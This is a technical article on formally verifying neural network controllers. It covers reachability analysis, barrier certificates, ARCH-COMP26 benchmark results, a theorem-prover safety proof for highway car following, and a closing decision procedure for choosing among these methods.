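| 2 | 0.08 to 0.12 | −0.62 to 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.016 to 0.024 | −1.28 to 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.003 to 0.005 | −2.27 to 2.28 |

If the unsafe set is x ≤ −0.1, this tool raises a false alarm at step two. By step four, its enclosure is larger than the domain.

A second cause is the wrapping effect, which comes from the shape of the enclosure. Suppose each step rotates a square of states by 45 degrees and the tool can store only upright boxes. The smallest upright box around a rotated square has sides √2 times as long as the square's, so the box grows by that factor at every step. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the sides of the box are 16 times as long.

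According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, early tools for neural controllers used such boxes and often had large errors for this reason. Later tools approximate the network's function over the current set, for example with a polynomial, which keeps the link between state and input. On [0.5, 1.5], the four-neuron controller lies between −0.7x − 0.1 and −0.7x − 0.05. Adding x to these bounds gives next states from 0.05 to 0.4, close to the true range of 0.1 to 0.4. The remaining error comes from the controller's kink at x = 1. Splitting the set there and handling the halves separately removes this error, but splitting along many variables multiplies the number of sets.

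#### Why the horizon is usually finite

Each step adds some error, so the enclosures may eventually become useless. Even exact sets for 50 steps prove nothing about step 51, unless a later enclosure lies entirely inside an earlier one. If one does, all later states stay within the enclosures already computed. In the example, no later enclosure lies inside an earlier one, because the true sets keep moving towards 0. But an engineer can enlarge the set at step one to [0, 0.6], which the loop maps into [0, 0.12]. Because [0, 0.12] lies inside [0, 0.6], the state then stays in [0, 0.6] forever.

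A one-way abstraction can also cover unlimited time. The one that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues build for the taxiing aircraft needs reachable sets for only one short time step from each cell. Their linear formula for the network must hold wherever the aircraft can go during that step, but computing where it can go requires the formula. They therefore guess a region from random simulations, enlarge it, fit the formula and compute the reachable set. If that set extends outside the region, they enlarge the region and try again.

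### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is zero or negative on one side of a boundary and positive on the other. For a discrete-time loop x(k+1) = f(x(k)), it must satisfy three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0.

Every trajectory then starts on the safe side and stays there for all time. In continuous time, the third condition can require B to decrease along the trajectory wherever B = 0.

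For the four-neuron loop, B(x) = −x is enough. It is negative on [1.5, 2] and positive for every x below zero, and if the current state is nonnegative, so is the next. This proves that x ≤ −0.02 is unreachable, which required 80 cells with the uniform grid. It also proves that no negative state is reachable, which no bisimulation grid of that kind could prove.

Barrier certificates don't need converging trajectories either. An example is the loop that alternates between −1.3 and 1.3, with initial states in [−1, 1] and the unsafe set |x| ≥ 1.4. B(x) = |x| − 1.35 satisfies all three conditions, although no finite abstraction of this loop has a precision below 0.65. A crude abstraction with a single state that always outputs 0 and ε = 1.3 would also work. But to prove that this ε is valid, the engineer has to show that the loop never leaves [−1.3, 1.3], which takes the same kind of argument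 as a barrier certificate.

#### Finding one with a neural network

For larger systems, B can itself be a neural network. Training penalises initial samples where B is positive, unsafe samples where B is not positive, and samples where B goes from non-positive to positive in one step. A solver then checks the trained network, as in the CEGIS loops described earlier. The search can still fail if the network is too small to represent any valid certificate.

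A counterexample rules out only the candidate. For the four-neuron loop with unsafe set x ≤ −0.1, a learner might propose B(x) = |x − 1.75| − 0.35, which is negative on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. The solver would reject it because the loop moves from 1.5 to 0.4, where B is 1. The state 0.4 is harmless, so the learner just needs a candidate that puts it on the safe side.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* lists it as an advantage that certificate methods don't need an explicit model of the system. This holds for training, which can use recorded trajectories, but the solver check described in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* uses full knowledge of the model. Without such a check, the certificate is tested but not proven. That paper also describes methods that train the controller and its certificate together,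 so an engineer who is free to change the controller can look for one that is easy to certify.

### Results of the 2026 competition

The best public evidence on reachability tools comes from an annual "friendly competition" at the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for neural network controllers. Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table covers the three tools that attempted most of them. A time alone means the tool proved the requirement, and "violated" means it found a real violation.

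| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | Undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | 0.4 s | Violated, 5.6 s | Violated, 1.2 s | Violated, 0.4 s |
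| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violated, 6.8 s | Violated, 6.1 s | Violated, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided |
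| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | Smaller initial set only, 227 s | Not proved | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Undecided | Not proved | Undecided |

The remaining benchmark is an aircraft collision avoidance system with nine networks. CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved three of its eight cases and found violations in the other five. The original requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but these cases fix one rule for choosing it, so the three proofs don't establish the full requirement.

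The quadrotor result is the most impressive in the table, because a uniform grid over 12 variables is impractical. However, only six of the variables have any initial uncertainty. CROWN-Reach also had to split the initial set into 1,024 parts, while JuliaReach succeeded only when the initial ranges were a hundredth as wide. For attitude control, each of the six variables starts in an interval of width 0.01. These proofs don't cover other starting states, whereas a bisimulation usually covers a whole domain.

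More control steps make verification harder. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, while the ReLU controller of the cart with the rotating weight acts 20 times in 20 seconds. CORA proved the cart-pole requirement only with each initial range cut to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the original volume.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on spacecraft docking to its nonlinear requirement, which allows a higher speed at a greater distance. Accumulated error may also have contributed, since JuliaReach proved the same requirement when the initial speed ranges were half as wide, and CORA's enclosure "explodes over time" although the simulated runs look stable.

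In the navigation results, CORA verified the second controller about 180 times faster than the first. The second controller was trained using sets of states instead of single states. An engineer who can retrain the network may gain more from training it this way than from using a better verifier.

Small differences in the model can also reverse a result. In three tools, the network updates its output at fixed times and holds it in between. In Immrax, the output changes continuously, and the single pendulum then violates its requirement, so a proof for one kind of update doesn't cover the other.

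The set of solved cases has hardly changed since 2025. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the time horizons are 40 seconds or less.

### A deductive proof for highway driving

A vehicle's safety guarantee must cover the whole trip, however long it lasts. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) prove such a guarantee for a car on a single lane with another car ahead or behind. They use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. People supply the main idea of the proof, and the prover checks every step.

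The proof first covers a set of permitted actions instead of one controller. When the car is behind another, the main condition compares the places where the two cars would stop:

x + v²/(2b) + L < x′ + v′²/(2b′).

Here x and v are the car's position and speed, b is the braking it can always achieve, and L is the length of a car. The car ahead has position x′, speed v′ and maximum braking b′. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², b′ = 9 m/s² and L = 5 m. The car needs 90 metres to stop and the one ahead needs 50, so the gap between their positions must exceed 45 metres.

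At that gap, the car may only brake. To keep its speed until the next decision, at most one second later, it needs another 30 metres, or 75 in total. To accelerate at 5 m/s² for that second, it needs 110 metres. If the controller follows these rules, the main condition holds at every decision, however long the trip. The condition therefore serves the same purpose as a barrier certificate, but it comes from the physics of braking and holds for all parameter values. The proof also allows the reaction time and braking power to vary within their limits.

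Prebet and colleagues then check whether a particular network follows the rules by deriving a formula from the proof and giving it to a network verifier. The first network failed, and the verifier found 14,917 regions of counterexamples in 3.6 hours. The network's training simulator rarely included emergency braking by the car ahead. In a test where that car always braked hard, the car controlled by the network crashed in 99.6 per cent of 1,000 runs, although every run started from a state where it could have avoided a crash.

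Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network with more emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 random test runs with a braking car ahead. But the verifier found 11,059 regions of counterexamples in 1.9 hours, and simulations started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car ahead. In 40 of these cases, the simulated car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof rules out. They traced such crashes to the simulator's coarse time steps, but with finer steps the network's own crash remained in almost all cases.

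The safety proof is still useful for a network that fails the check. A runtime monitor can test each action against the same formula and replace a forbidden one with braking. With this monitor, the first network had no crashes in the test where it had almost always crashed without it. The guarantee then applies to the network and monitor together, and it depends on correct measurements of the other car's position and speed.

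### How the methods compare

| | Set-based reachability | Barrier certificate | Approximate bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time covered | Usually a fixed horizon | Unlimited | Unlimited if the relation is |
| New unsafe set | Reuse the enclosures | Often needs a new certificate | Reuse the abstraction |
| New initial set | Usually start again | Reuse if B ≤ 0 there | Reuse within the domain |
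| Converging trajectories | Not required, but they keep enclosures small | Not required | Usually required for a small ε |
| After a failure | Shows when and where the enclosure meets the unsafe set | Rules out one candidate | Shows how much ε must shrink, or proves the system unsafe |

Of these failures, only the failure of an approximate bisimulation can prove the loop unsafe. Reachability tools usually search for violations separately. CORA, for example, first simulates random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA encloses that single run to confirm that the violation isn't a numerical error.

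None of the competition's four tools builds an approximate bisimulation, so its results can't show which approach is better on the same neural loop. For linear systems without a network, the 100-variable example of Girard and Pappas favours abstraction over direct reachability. That result doesn't extend to systems with a neural controller, where finding a bisimulation function is much harder.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* is sceptical of discrete abstractions for learned controllers. It judges a faithful discrete model unrealistic in most cases, as quoted at the start, and ranks abstraction methods as the most formal but least scalable, followed by reachability and then certificates, which are the most scalable. It also observes that researchers increasingly favour scalable numerical methods.

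A defender of approximate bisimulation can point to the stated error ε, which makes perfect faithfulness unnecessary, and to abstractions that aren't discrete. There are also three kinds of task where the extra work can pay off:

- **Many requirements.** Suppose an abstraction takes an hour to build and a minute to check per requirement, while direct verification takes ten minutes per requirement. The abstraction is faster from the seventh requirement onwards. But if only the unsafe set changes, reachability can reuse its enclosures too, so the advantage depends on changes to the initial set or the kind of requirement.
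- **Temporal requirements.** A finite abstraction lets the engineer use standard model checkers for requirements about the order of events over unlimited time. This advantage has narrowed, since the survey describes work from 2023 that extends reachability methods to a temporal logic for real-valued signals.
- **Composition.** An engineer can replace one part of a large system with its abstraction and reuse that abstraction wherever the part appears, as in the ring of rooms.

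All three replies depend on the existence of a useful ε. There may be none for a trained controller that amplifies small differences, and the other methods can still succeed in that case. Retraining also weakens the case for reuse, because the engineer then has to prove a new ε or at least bound the effect of the change.

### A short decision procedure

1. Simulate the loop, starting with the corners of the initial set. If a run is unsafe, confirm it with a tool that bounds numerical errors, and fix the controller.
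2. For one requirement over a fixed, short horizon, use set-based reachability. If the result is undecided, split the initial set. If that takes too long, retrain the controller with a method that makes it easier to verify.
3. For one requirement over unlimited time, look for a barrier certificate. If the physics suggests a simple safe region, as stopping distances do for cars, try a deductive proof first, because it can cover every controller that follows the rules.
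4. For many requirements, temporal logic or repeated parts, estimate the cost of a bisimulation before building anything. Find a contraction factor L for the region where trajectories go, and set ε below the smallest safety margin. For a grid, the half-width can then be at most (1 − L)ε, which gives the number of cells.
5. If L is 1 or more, try several steps at once or another measure of distance. If that fails, or if the grid is too large, use a one-way abstraction or return to step 2 or 3.
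6. If no proof succeeds, don't rely on the network alone. Add a runtime monitor with a fallback action that has its own safety proof.
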